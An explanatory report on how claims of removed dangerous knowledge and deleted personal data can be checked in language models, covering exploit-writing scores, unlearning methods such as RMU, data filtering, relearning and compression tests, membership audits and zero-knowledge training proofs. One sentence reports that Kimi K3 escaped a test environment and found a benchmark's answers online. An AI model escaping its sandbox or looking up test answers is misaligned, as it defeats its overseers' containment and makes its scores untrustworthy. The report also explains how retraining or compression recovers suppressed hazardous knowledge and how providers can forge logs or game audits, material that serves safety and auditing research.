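Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A model passes a task if it writes a working exploit within three attempts.

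| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The two K3.1 Pro scores come from differently trained versions, so comparing them shows the effect of the removal. Further training raised K3's score by 57.2 points without the removal and by 47.7 points with it. The removal therefore prevented about a sixth of the gain.

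These scores can't confirm that Moonshot removed all the material from its data, but they show that the released model can still write exploits for most of the flaws in the test. K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, so removing material from the later training would not remove what K3 had already learned. Moonshot's claim about the result was only that the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

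Outsiders can test the released weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. But without the 90.5% version, outsiders can't check how much difference the removal made.

Even a score of 5% would not have shown that the knowledge was gone, because a model can fail a test for other reasons.

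### Refusing, suppressing and not knowing

A model that *refuses* has learned to decline requests it could answer. Anyone with the weights can usually train the refusals away. If a developer has *suppressed* the knowledge, the model tries to answer and fails, but the weights still contain most of what it needs. A model that does *not know* never learned the material or has lost it. Only this last case fits the claim that a developer removed the knowledge.

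Researchers often measure dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are a proxy because they cover background knowledge an attacker would need rather than instructions for an attack.

Guessing gives a score of 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

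a = k + (1 − k)/4, and therefore k = (a − 0.25)/0.75

An accuracy of 83% then means that the model answers about 77% of the questions without guessing, and an accuracy of 44% means that it answers about 25% without guessing.

A score near 25% doesn't show whether a model has lost only the dangerous knowledge or its abilities in general. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares nine unlearning methods, which change a trained model so that it no longer holds certain knowledge. The crudest, gradient ascent, trains the model to give text on the dangerous subject a lower probability. It reduced a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 25.0%, but it also severely damaged the model's other abilities. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 82.4% to 28.1%, and it could no longer solve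 any problems on a school mathematics test.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, try to distinguish suppression from erasure by looking inside the model. They estimate how much each connection in the original model contributes to its answers on the dangerous subject, then repeat the estimate after unlearning. If s(e) and s′(e) are the contributions of connection e before and after, they compute

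CAD = Σ |s(e) − s′(e)| / Σ |s(e)|

with both sums over the connections that mattered most in the original model. A value near 0 means that the model still uses the same connections and something later in the network blocks the answer. A value near 1 means that those connections no longer do the same work. General damage to the model can also produce a high value, so Sadhu and colleagues combine this measure with others. The calculation also requires the model from before the unlearning, which a developer may not want to publish.

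### Unlearning after training

The best-known method for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which its developers published together with WMDP. (Deleting a particular person's records is a separate problem.) RMU trains the model to produce useless activations whenever it reads about the dangerous subject. Jin and colleagues write the loss as

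L = average over dangerous text of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α · average over ordinary text of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the model's activation for token t at a chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the activation before unlearning. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, c sets its length, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes all activations on dangerous text towards the same meaningless vector, and the second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were.

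On the Qwen model, RMU lowered the biology score from 83.2% to 44.1% and left the MMLU score at 82.4%. It lowered the cybersecurity score from 57.6% to 27.5%, close to what guessing would score.

But this loss doesn't require the model to lose any facts. It only trains the model to produce useless activations at one layer, and later layers could still contain the knowledge. If so, further training would only have to undo the misdirection to make it available again.

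### Keeping the knowledge out of training

A developer who trains a model from scratch can filter the data instead. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested this on medicine as a harmless proxy, because the models were too small to show dangerous abilities. The filtering was meant to keep the models from learning medicine while still letting them learn related biology.

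One study compared filtering whole documents with filtering individual tokens. A mostly harmless document can contain a few useful sentences on the unwanted subject, and a model can learn from them. For example, GPT-2 learned some basic French from training documents that were in English except for occasional French phrases.

Filtering tokens worked much better than filtering documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained on token-filtered data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

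Filtering depends on a classifier to decide what to remove, and the classifier makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of documents on hazardous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flags belong to that category. Using it would remove more than 8% of the training data.

Their own method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), is designed to tolerate such mistakes. It reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject:

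1. When the model trains on text labelled as the unwanted subject, only the reserved part changes.
2. When it trains on text that is clearly about something else, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
3. Text with an uncertain label can change both parts.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The third step lets little dangerous knowledge into the rest of the network, because once the reserved part has started to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this with English and Spanish stories, leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many.

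### Relearning tests

A relearning test retrains the model on the supposedly removed subject and measures how much training it needs to match a baseline model that had nothing removed. If it needs very little, the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

Shilov and colleagues ran this test on 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia, with ordinary biology as the removed subject. Each retraining step used about 260,000 tokens of biology text and the same amount of other text.

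| How they removed biology | Steps to reach the baseline | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter: biology articles only | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter: also medicine, chemistry and the environment | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data had about 137 million tokens of biology. The RMU model needed less than a tenth of that amount to catch up, while the strictly filtered model needed two thirds, as one might expect from a model that has to learn most of the subject.

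SGTM matched strict filtering while losing less knowledge of medicine and chemistry. But it also made the model slightly worse in general, which could slow any kind of learning. When Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with filtered models that had the same general performance, the later part of its retraining looked like that of the weakly filtered model.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make a model harder to retrain than one that had merely missed the material. They again used medicine as a proxy. They first filtered out the documents with the most medical content, a fifth of all the training tokens. They then used some of these documents to train the model in reverse. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one that moved the weights θ in the direction that raises the loss:

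θ ← θ + c η ∇L(θ), where L is the loss on the medical documents

The factor c makes this step larger than an ordinary one. It was 5 for most models and 3 for the largest. The table shows how many tokens of medical research articles each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | RMU after filtering | DETER | DETER compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
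| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 times |

The advantage grew with size, but 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of the largest model's training data. Every method in the experiment reached the baseline within the budget the researchers allowed.

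Glarou and Jaggi also found an example of how little a test straight after removal can reveal. They trained two versions of a 113-million-parameter model that differed in whether the ordinary and reverse steps shared the optimiser's running averages. Removal raised the loss on medical text by 0.47 in one version and by 10.99 in the other, which made the average token about 59,000 times less likely. Yet the two versions needed almost the same amount of retraining, respectively 1.66 and 1.62 times as much as with filtering alone.

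### Does retraining recover knowledge or teach it?

Retraining supplies text on the removed subject, so the model might learn the subject from scratch. In that case, a quick return to the baseline would reflect the retraining text more than what the weights had contained before retraining.

A filtered model helps answer this objection because it shows how much of the same text is needed to teach the subject to a model that missed most of it. In Shilov's experiment, the model treated with RMU needed about a seventh as much text as the strictly filtered one, most likely because knowledge was left in its weights. But an outsider usually can't afford to train a filtered version of a large model for comparison.

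Another approach is to retrain the model on unrelated text. Jin and colleagues trained the Qwen model on 250 million tokens of general instructions with the life-science material removed. The RMU version's score on the biology questions rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. With the same training, the original model's score rose from 83.2% to 84.0%, so the instructions taught very little biology. Most of the RMU version's 34-point rise must have come from knowledge that RMU had only suppressed.

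The most direct way to test such a claim is to retrain the model on some of the supposedly removed facts and then ask it about the rest. Suppose a developer says that a model no longer knows the birthdays of 1,000 unrelated people. A tester retrains it on 500 of them and then asks about the other 500, with four options per question. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help anyone guess another's, so the retraining can't have taught the answers. If accuracy on these questions rises from 25% to 80%, the model still had the information. Even 29% would be suspicious, because guessing would give a score that high only about 2% of the time.

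This works only if the held-back facts are independent of the others, which is harder to arrange in biology, where one fact often implies another. The SGTM and DETER experiments measured how well the models predicted separate articles on the removed subject. This is a weaker check because articles on the same subject share vocabulary, style and common facts. In the DETER experiment, the largest filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, about the length of a novel. That is too little text to teach much medicine, so the model probably picked up the style of medical articles or still had some medical knowledge from documents that the filter had missed.

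The DETER results also show that slow relearning doesn't measure ignorance alone. Training a model in reverse on medical documents seems to have left its weights in a state from which medicine is harder to learn. It didn't make the model 20 times as ignorant of medicine as one that never saw the documents. Making medicine harder to learn may be just as useful for safety, but slow relearning is then evidence that retraining is harder, not that the knowledge is absent.

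### Removable experts

Jin and colleagues propose REX, a method for removing a subject from an existing mixture-of-experts model, so that developers don't have to train a large model from scratch. Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

REX adds eight new experts to every layer. During further training, dangerous text changes only the new experts and the router, while general text trains the original experts to work without the new ones. The developer then deletes the new experts from the public version and can keep the full version for approved users, such as biosecurity researchers.

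The public version of the Qwen model scored 32.4% on the WMDP biology questions, and putting the new experts back raised this to 80.8%. The low score comes from both deleting the experts and the round of RMU that REX applies to the remaining weights. The two effects can be separated for another model, Intern-S2. Deleting the experts lowered its score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6%. More than two thirds of the drop therefore came from RMU, which retraining can easily undo.

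Jin and colleagues report that REX withstands the 250 million tokens of general training much better than RMU does. The Qwen model ended at 42.8% with REX and 78.3% with RMU, and Intern-S2 ended at 55.0% with REX and 82.0% with RMU.

However, the researchers trained the RMU version directly, while for REX they trained the full model with the new experts in place and deleted them afterwards. Deleting the experts could therefore also remove dangerous knowledge they had absorbed during this training. The REX procedure is a realistic test for a developer who wants to keep improving a model before release. It doesn't show what would happen if someone downloaded the public version, which no longer has those experts, and trained that. Anyone who relies on a relearning result should check which weights the testers retrained.

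### Knowledge that returns after compression

Removed knowledge can also come back without retraining when a model is compressed, which many users do to run it on cheaper hardware. 4-bit compression rounds each weight to one of 16 values, which are scaled to fit the weights around it.

Sadhu and colleagues explain why rounding a model's weights to compress it can undo unlearning. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the smallest gap between neighbouring allowed values is about 0.00084. An unlearning method that spreads its changes over all the weights without harming the model's other abilities can move a typical weight by only about 0.000002. Suppose the two nearest allowed values are 0.0100 and 0.0108. A weight of 0.010200 rounds to 0.0100, and still does after unlearning moves it to 0.010202. When this happens to nearly every weight, the compressed model is almost the same as a compressed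 copy of the original.

They tested six existing methods on this Llama model with the WMDP biology questions. Where a method had clearly lowered the score, compression raised it again by roughly five to seven percentage points. Earlier research they cite reported that compression could restore up to 83% of the removed knowledge. The methods that withstood compression mostly did so because they had changed very little, lowering the score by an average of only 1.6 points across a larger set of experiments.

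The MANSU method concentrates the changes in about 3% of the weights and makes each change at least as large as the gap between rounded values, so the removal survives rounding. The model's score fell by another four points after compression. However, someone who retrains the model can still make changes as large as they like.

An auditor who has the weights can easily compress the model and test it for the knowledge the developer claims to have removed. The developer's score for the uncompressed model may not apply to the version most people run.

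### What a pass means

Suppose that testers try several retraining procedures, and that procedure i needs Nᵢ tokens to bring the model back to the baseline. If N* is the smallest number of tokens that any possible procedure would need, then

N* ≤ min(N₁, N₂, …, Nₖ)

The testers' best result is therefore an upper limit on what a skilled attacker would need. If they stop at a budget of B tokens and no procedure has succeeded, they have shown that Nᵢ is greater than B for each attack they tried, but N* could still be smaller than B.

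A pass can support a statement such as "four retraining procedures, each with up to 100 million tokens of text on the subject, did not raise the model's score above 35%," but not "the model does not contain this knowledge." The statement means more if the testers tried hard to recover the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi, for example, chose the learning rate and schedule that brought each model back to the baseline with the fewest tokens. Using one fixed setting for every model could make a removal method look stronger than it is.

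The models being compared must also come from the same experiment. Shilov's test and the DETER experiment used different data, baselines and training settings, so their token counts don't show that strict filtering is better than DETER. The strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens of retraining in Shilov's test, while the largest DETER model needed about two million in the DETER experiment. Within that experiment, DETER took 20 times as much retraining as filtering.

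Much of the strongest evidence that a model can be kept from learning something during training comes from small models and harmless subjects. Token filtering and DETER concern medicine, and the SGTM relearning test concerns ordinary biology. None of the models in these experiments had more than 1.8 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The WMDP experiments use larger models and cover the subjects developers worry about, but they test knowledge only through multiple-choice questions. A model might recognise the right answer but be unable to help with a real task, or the reverse.

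A model that lacks some knowledge may still be able to use it if someone supplies it. Shilov and colleagues expect that SGTM, like filtering, would give little protection against a user who puts the dangerous information in the prompt. A model with internet access might also look the information up. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 and found a benchmark's answers online.

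A relearning test could measure how much training on security tasks it would take to raise the released version of K3.1 Pro's score from 81% to 90.5%. Moonshot has both versions and the test that produced these scores, so it could publish the result. Outsiders can retrain the public weights, but they would have to use a different test and would have no unfiltered version as a baseline.

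## Checking that a person's or publisher's data was deleted

Suppose a clinic finetunes a model on 10,000 patient letters, and one patient later asks the clinic to delete theirs. The clinic removes that patient's letters from its files and says the model no longer retains anything from them. Removing the files prevents future use, but the weights still contain whatever the model learned from the letters. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, but *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) points out that the regulation doesn't define how to test a trained model for the deleted data's remaining influence.

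In *exact unlearning*, the provider discards the model and trains a new one without the deleted records. For a finetune, the provider starts again from the same base model. The SISA method reduces the retraining needed by splitting the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so deleting a record requires retraining only one of them.

In *approximate unlearning*, the provider changes the weights of the existing model instead. One method keeps a record of every training update and subtracts those that involved the deleted data. The result is approximate because later updates would have been different without the subtracted ones.

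Deleting a person's or publisher's data from a model does not necessarily stop the model from reproducing the content. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) distinguishes deleting a record from erasing its content, regardless of which training data the model learned it from. In one experiment, the training data contained a secret both in an ordinary document and in documents that linked it to a particular prompt. An unlearning method removed the ordinary document's influence until the model passed a standard check for having forgotten the secret. The model still produced the secret every time it was given the prompt, because the linked documents were part of the data that the method was meant to keep. A publisher could face the same problem if other websites in the training data quote its articles.

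### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined how close an approximate method must come to retraining. Training involves chance, so the definition compares the probabilities of ending up with different models. Let A be the training procedure, D the dataset, x the deleted record and M the removal method. The method achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

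P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D without x) ∈ T) + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. In words, any result must be almost as likely when the provider removes x after training as when the provider never used it. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Retraining from scratch achieves ε = 0.

The definition limits how often any test can flag models as still containing traces of x after its removal. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, a test that flags 1% of models that never used x can flag at most 2.7% of models from which x was removed. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, so the guarantee would allow the same test to flag every model from which x was removed.

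A model can reveal a deleted record even if its weights are close to those of a model retrained without it. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which one weight would be exactly zero without the deleted record. If the removal method leaves that weight at 0.001, the non-zero value reveals that the record was in the training data. Their method adds random noise during training to hide what remains. They proved its guarantee for linear models, and only a few later methods have guarantees that apply to neural networks.

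### Why the weights can't settle the claim

Certified removal is a property of the procedures A and M, not of one finished model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues first argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) that any sound definition of unlearning must apply to procedures, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

A training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch of two records has gradients of 2 and 4. A batch with gradients of 1 and 5 has the same average, 3, so it would change the weight by the same amount. If only the first batch contains the patient's letter, nobody can tell from the new weight whether the trainer used the letter.

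A training log is not enough to prove that a record was deleted. The log lists the batches and saved weights for each step, and a verifier checks it by recomputing some of the steps. Thudi and colleagues showed that a provider could leave the model unchanged and, in the log, replace the batches containing the deleted record with others that give nearly the same updates. The result would be a plausible log of a training run without the record. If unlearning is defined by the model's weights, the same model would then have both learned the record and unlearned it. They conclude that the only auditable claim a provider can make is about the algorithm it ran.

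Later work suggests that such forgeries are easier to catch than this implies. Repeating even an honest training step on other hardware gives slightly different results because of rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that existing forgeries often produce errors several orders of magnitude larger than this, so a verifier who allows only for hardware noise would reject them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows that, for linear regression and one-layer networks, the data points that could exactly replace a deleted one have measure zero, so a randomly chosen point would almost never work. This doesn't rule out duplicates, since either of two identical patient records can replace the other.

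These findings help a verifier who has the log, but not one who has only the final weights. For a small finetune, an auditor could rerun the training from the base model without the deleted records and compare the saved weights step by step. The auditor would need all the remaining data, which here is other patients' letters. Cryptographic proofs, covered in the next section, may remove that need. *zkUnlearner* (2025), for example, is a proof system for unlearning designed to resist two known forging methods.

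### When a membership test fails

Many audits run a membership test on the deleted records instead of examining the deletion procedure, and conclude from a negative result that the model has forgotten them. For some LoRA adapters, a negative result is nearly worthless as evidence, because the test misses almost every training text even when nobody has removed anything.

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, also point out that membership tests distinguish training records from records the model has never seen, but unlearned records may not resemble either group. For example, many unlearning methods raise the loss on the deleted records. If they raise it too far, a test that looks only for low losses will indicate that the records were deleted, even though the unusually high loss reveals them.

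Sun and colleagues propose estimating how far the deleted records have moved towards the unseen ones. They compare the features that the model computes for known training records (F_m), unseen records (F_n) and deleted records (F_u), and find the value of ρ that gives the best fit to

F_u ≈ (1 − ρ) F_m + ρ F_n

A ρ of 1 means that the deleted records look entirely unseen. The method avoids training extra models, but it does not fit well with the paper's own argument. If the deleted records resemble neither seen nor unseen records, no mixture of the two will describe them well.

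### Comparison with a retrained model

A model retrained without the deleted records shows what a test should report after a real deletion. Gulati and Wunder used such models to check a membership test before relying on it. They finetuned two language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 records using LoRA adapters, then repeated the finetune without 200 of those records. They did this three times with scientific abstracts and three times with book excerpts.

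The researchers scored each record by dividing its loss under the model being tested by its loss under the base model. They compared the scores of the deleted records with those of other records labelled as unseen, and counted an average AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 as guessing. The table shows the results for the retrained models.

| Records | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.474 | 0.473 |
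| Book excerpts | 0.122 | 0.257 |

An auditor using this test on the books would have rejected a perfect deletion. The "unseen" books came from a different pool than the deleted ones, so the test may have been detecting differences between the pools. When Gulati and Wunder compared the deleted books with unused excerpts from the same pool, Qwen's AUC moved from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this comparison only for Qwen, and only after seeing the problem.

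They then used the abstracts to judge three approximate methods on the Llama model. To pass, a model needed an AUC near 0.5 and could not have more than 10% higher perplexity on other text. Its loss on the deleted records also had to move towards that of the retrained model, which they measured as

shift = (L_unlearned − L_before) / (L_retrained − L_before)

where each L is the average loss on the deleted records. If the loss was 2.0 before deletion, 2.4 after retraining and 2.3 after approximate unlearning, the shift would be 0.75. They required at least 0.5 for the deleted records and a change of no more than 0.2, on the same scale, for the records to keep.

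Retraining passed in all three runs, but no tested setting of the approximate methods did. One method trains the model in reverse on the deleted records and normally on the others. At four of the seven strengths tested, its average AUC was in the accepted range, but perplexity on the records to keep was 13 to 49 million times as high as before. An auditor who used only the membership test would have approved these ruined models.

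The shift also needs a control, because an ordinary update on 200 new abstracts, with no deletion, produced a shift of 0.13. Retraining took 150 steps instead of 186 because it used fewer records, and the shorter training may explain a little of the difference between the two models.

Training runs also differ by chance, so one retrained model may not be enough. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) trains several models with the deleted data and several without it, then computes

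d′ = (average loss without − average loss with) / s

where the losses are on the deleted data and s is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups. If the averages are 2.06 and 2.00 and s is 0.02, d′ is 3 and the groups barely overlap, so an auditor can usually see which group a provider's model resembles. If s is 0.10, d′ is only 0.6 and a single model's loss says little. An owner or appointed auditor could arrange these runs, but the patient could not.

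A provider with enough compute to retrain for every request can simply release the retrained model. Gulati and Wunder suggest retraining for a few sample requests to test the audit, then using the audit to judge methods that need less compute.

### Canaries and statistical audits

Users who might later want their data deleted can plant a canary in it, as in copyright audits. They can use the canary to show that the model trained on their data, then test for it again after the deletion. Some schemes plant a backdoor trigger instead.

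If the response disappears, however, this shows only that the model no longer responds to the canary or trigger. Sun and colleagues note that a defence against backdoors can remove the response without removing anything else. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) cites research showing that a dishonest provider can also game backdoor schemes.

Their own audit tests the removal method, not one particular model:

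1. The auditor divides some records into batches and picks half of the batches at random.
2. The auditor trains a model on the chosen batches and the rest of the data, then applies the removal method to the chosen batches.
3. The auditor tries to work out from the resulting model which batches were chosen.
4. After many repetitions, the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε.

With six batches, there are 20 ways to choose three. If the method guarantees some ε with δ = 0, the auditor's chance of naming the right three is at most

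e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

The factor of 2 comes from comparing two models after removal, each of which may differ from a retrained model by ε. At ε = 0 the auditor can do no better than guess, with a 1 in 20 chance of being right. Ignoring sampling error, an auditor who was right 90% of the time would show that ε is at least about 2.6.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested a small image classifier and a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays. The table gives the lower bounds on ε for three methods when the images to delete were chosen at random.

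| Removal method | Images | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining data | 81.5 | 16.06 |
| Reverse training on the deleted data | 79.5 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.18 |

A bound of 142.5 gives practically no guarantee. The Hessian-based method does have a proof, but the proof assumes a convex loss, and a neural network's loss isn't convex. A provider could therefore cite a correct theorem that doesn't apply to its model.

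Two methods whose proofs do apply to neural networks had much lower bounds. For one of them, the bound stayed near zero even with settings that guaranteed only ε = 100,000, so a low bound can't confirm that removal worked. The auditor used six batches and 100 runs for this method. By the formula above, even 100 correct guesses would only have shown that ε was above about 3.

### Looking inside the model

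Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a provider that controls a model's outputs can pass output-only checks without removing anything. Their alternative compares the activations of the original and unlearned models. It measures which units are most active, how far each record's activation vector has moved, whether the record still has the same nearest neighbours, and how close it is to similar records. The check requires at least two of these to have changed more for the deleted records than for comparable records the provider kept.

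The verifier was right 98.9% of the time when the deletion request covered a whole class of images, such as one person's face, and 94.9% of the time when it covered individual images. All the models were image classifiers, mostly convolutional networks, so the figures may not apply to language models. The verifier needs both models' activations, the deleted data and a sample of the remaining data, but not the weights or training logs. Its result also depends on the submitted model being the one the provider uses.

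These accuracies depend on what counts as a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues counted an acceptance as correct if the provider had run any recognised unlearning method, even an approximate one. The verifier accepted about 95% of the models treated with the SCRUB method after requests to delete individual images, but no SCRUB setting passed Gulati and Wunder's stricter test on a language model. The verifier is therefore good at detecting that someone ran an unlearning method, but this does not establish that the records' influence is gone. It can also miss an incomplete deletion. When the provider had removed only 75% of the requested images, the verifier still accepted the model 65% of the time for requests covering individual images and 84% of the time for requests covering whole classes.

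In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) examined language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, finetuned on profiles of invented authors. They trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a text was one it was meant to forget. They then estimated how much of this information, which is at most one bit because the answer is yes or no, was present both before and after unlearning.

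| Llama model after | Remaining information |
|---|---|
| Reverse training on the deleted texts | 0.41 bits |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.26 bits |
| RMU | 0.08 bits |
| Retraining without the texts | 0.002 bits |

The near-zero figure for retraining is an important control. If the classifiers had only detected a difference in subject or style between the two groups of texts, they would probably have detected it in the retrained model too.

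RMU did best of the approximate methods, even though relearning largely undid its effects in the test on dangerous knowledge. RMU is designed to scramble activations, so an audit that relies on them may overstate how well it works. The estimate is also a lower bound, so a high value is good evidence that information remains, but a low value is weak evidence that it is gone.

### Who can run the check

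Most of these checks require the deleted records. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes behavioural checks as queries related to the forgotten data, and the methods that examine activations also need the records as input. To make such checks possible, the provider has to keep a copy of the records for the auditor, which leaves the deletion incomplete.

The person who made the request can sometimes supply the records. The patient may have kept the letters, but few people have a copy of their browsing history. Otherwise, the provider could change the model and let an auditor test it before deleting the last copy of the records, but nobody could repeat the audit later. A cryptographic fingerprint of the records, called a commitment, would let a later auditor confirm that a supplied copy is genuine, but the auditor would still need that copy to test the model.

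Many checks also need the model from before the deletion, which creates a privacy risk. Gulati and Wunder compared each record's loss before and after retraining, and could tell deleted training records from retained ones with an AUC above 0.99. They calculate that if one record were deleted for every 100 kept, between 37% and 79% of the records flagged by their two best detectors would be ones that had been deleted. If a finetune can be downloaded, anyone who kept the old version can make this comparison for records they already have, and may learn who asked for deletion.

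*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) argues that the provider still owes the user some evidence. The researchers measure how much the log-probability of each response token falls, on average, from the original model to the unlearned one, and test whether this separates the deleted data from the rest. They also require that the model forgets the deleted data, keeps its other knowledge and doesn't reveal to outsiders what it forgot. None of the eleven unlearning methods they tested met all four conditions.

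Their solution trains the unlearned model directly to increase this difference, which makes the difference weaker evidence that the records no longer influence the model. It then uses the original model to draft every reply and rejects drafts that the audit measure would flag. A provider that used this system would still be running a model trained on the deleted records.

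## Proofs about training on data that stays secret

Most checks on a deletion require the deleted records, but the people described in them may not want an auditor to read them. If the trainer cooperates, cryptography can make some checks possible without showing anyone the records. Suppose a hospital finetunes an open model on 10,000 patient letters and offers the model to other hospitals. The buyers want to know that the hospital used only letters it had permission to use, but it can't legally show them the letters. It can instead commit cryptographically to its dataset in advance and later prove facts about the training without revealing any letter.

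### Committing to the records

The hospital starts with a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string. Nobody knows how to find two files with the same hash, so publishing a file's hash commits the hospital to that file.

To commit to many records at once, it can build a Merkle tree. With four records, it hashes each one to get a, b, c and d, then publishes only

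root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

where H is the hash function. To prove that the third record is in the set, the hospital reveals c, d and H(a, b), and the verifier recomputes the root. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one of 10,000 letters needs only 14 besides the letter's own.

A plain hash can leak a short record, because anyone could hash a patient's name with a likely diagnosis and look for a match. To prevent this, the hospital mixes a secret random number into each hash.

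### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain that the prover first writes the computation as equations over a finite field, such as the whole numbers modulo a large prime. Training suits this form because it consists mostly of multiplications and additions. For other functions, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

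There are too many equations to check individually, so the prover combines them into a claim that two polynomials are equal. In the simplest case, two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the verifier compares them at one of p possible points, chosen at random, a false claim passes with a probability of at most d/p. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang et al., 2025) uses a p of about 2²⁵⁴. Even with a degree of one million, a false claim would pass about once in 10⁷⁰ attempts.

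The hospital must commit to its numbers before anyone picks the random point, because otherwise it could choose polynomials that agree at that point but differ elsewhere. The commitment also lets the hospital prove the polynomials' values at that point while keeping the rest secret.

### Proving that training used only the committed letters

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, combine these tools to cover a whole finetune. The hospital would proceed as follows:

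1. Before training, it publishes a commitment to the letters, the hash h₀ of the base model, and the hash of a training program that fixes the optimiser, learning rate, adapter rank and so on.
2. It draws each batch either from a published random seed, so that anyone can check the choice, or secretly, with a proof that every letter in the batch is in the committed set.
3. For each step t, it proves that the declared update on that batch turns the model with hash hₜ into the model with hash hₜ₊₁.
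4. It merges the step proofs into one short proof that covers the whole chain from h₀ to the finished model.

A valid proof supports the claim that the trainer used only the declared data, which no test of the finished model can establish. The program can also set quotas. In one simulation, it capped medical items at 5% of each pass through the data, and an auditor confirmed that the cap was met in under 200 milliseconds, without reading any of them.

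Akgül and colleagues used LoRA adapters and texts of 2,048 tokens. On a server with several large GPUs, each training step took 16.8 seconds to prove at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. Their main dataset had 200,000 examples in batches of 64, so one pass takes 3,125 steps, and proving them one after another would take about 15 hours at rank 8. These times are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't name the base model or give its size.

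Liao and colleagues name their models, which have 3 to 13 billion parameters. Proving a step with a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds, and generating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. At 122 seconds per step, proving one pass through the hospital's 10,000 letters would take two weeks on one GPU, not counting the commitments. More GPUs would shorten this, because the hospital can prove many steps in parallel once it has finished training.

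The arithmetic in these proofs rounds decimals and approximates some functions, which raised perplexity by 2% to 3% in experiments by Akgül and colleagues. Their proof also accepts any update within a tolerance of the exact result. They describe a tolerance for each coordinate of at least 0.003 by default. If each coordinate is a single weight, this is a serious weakness. With Adam and a step size of 0.0001, an honest update moves a weight by only about 0.0001, so a dishonest trainer could add changes 30 times as large. However, the proof failed when they altered the optimiser's settings, which suggests that their program uses a tighter limit than they describe.

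### Testing the finished model on texts chosen later

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove a property of the finished model and leave out the training. The trainer commits to the final weights θ, and only then does the auditor choose a set of texts S. The trainer proves that

v = L(f_θ(S))

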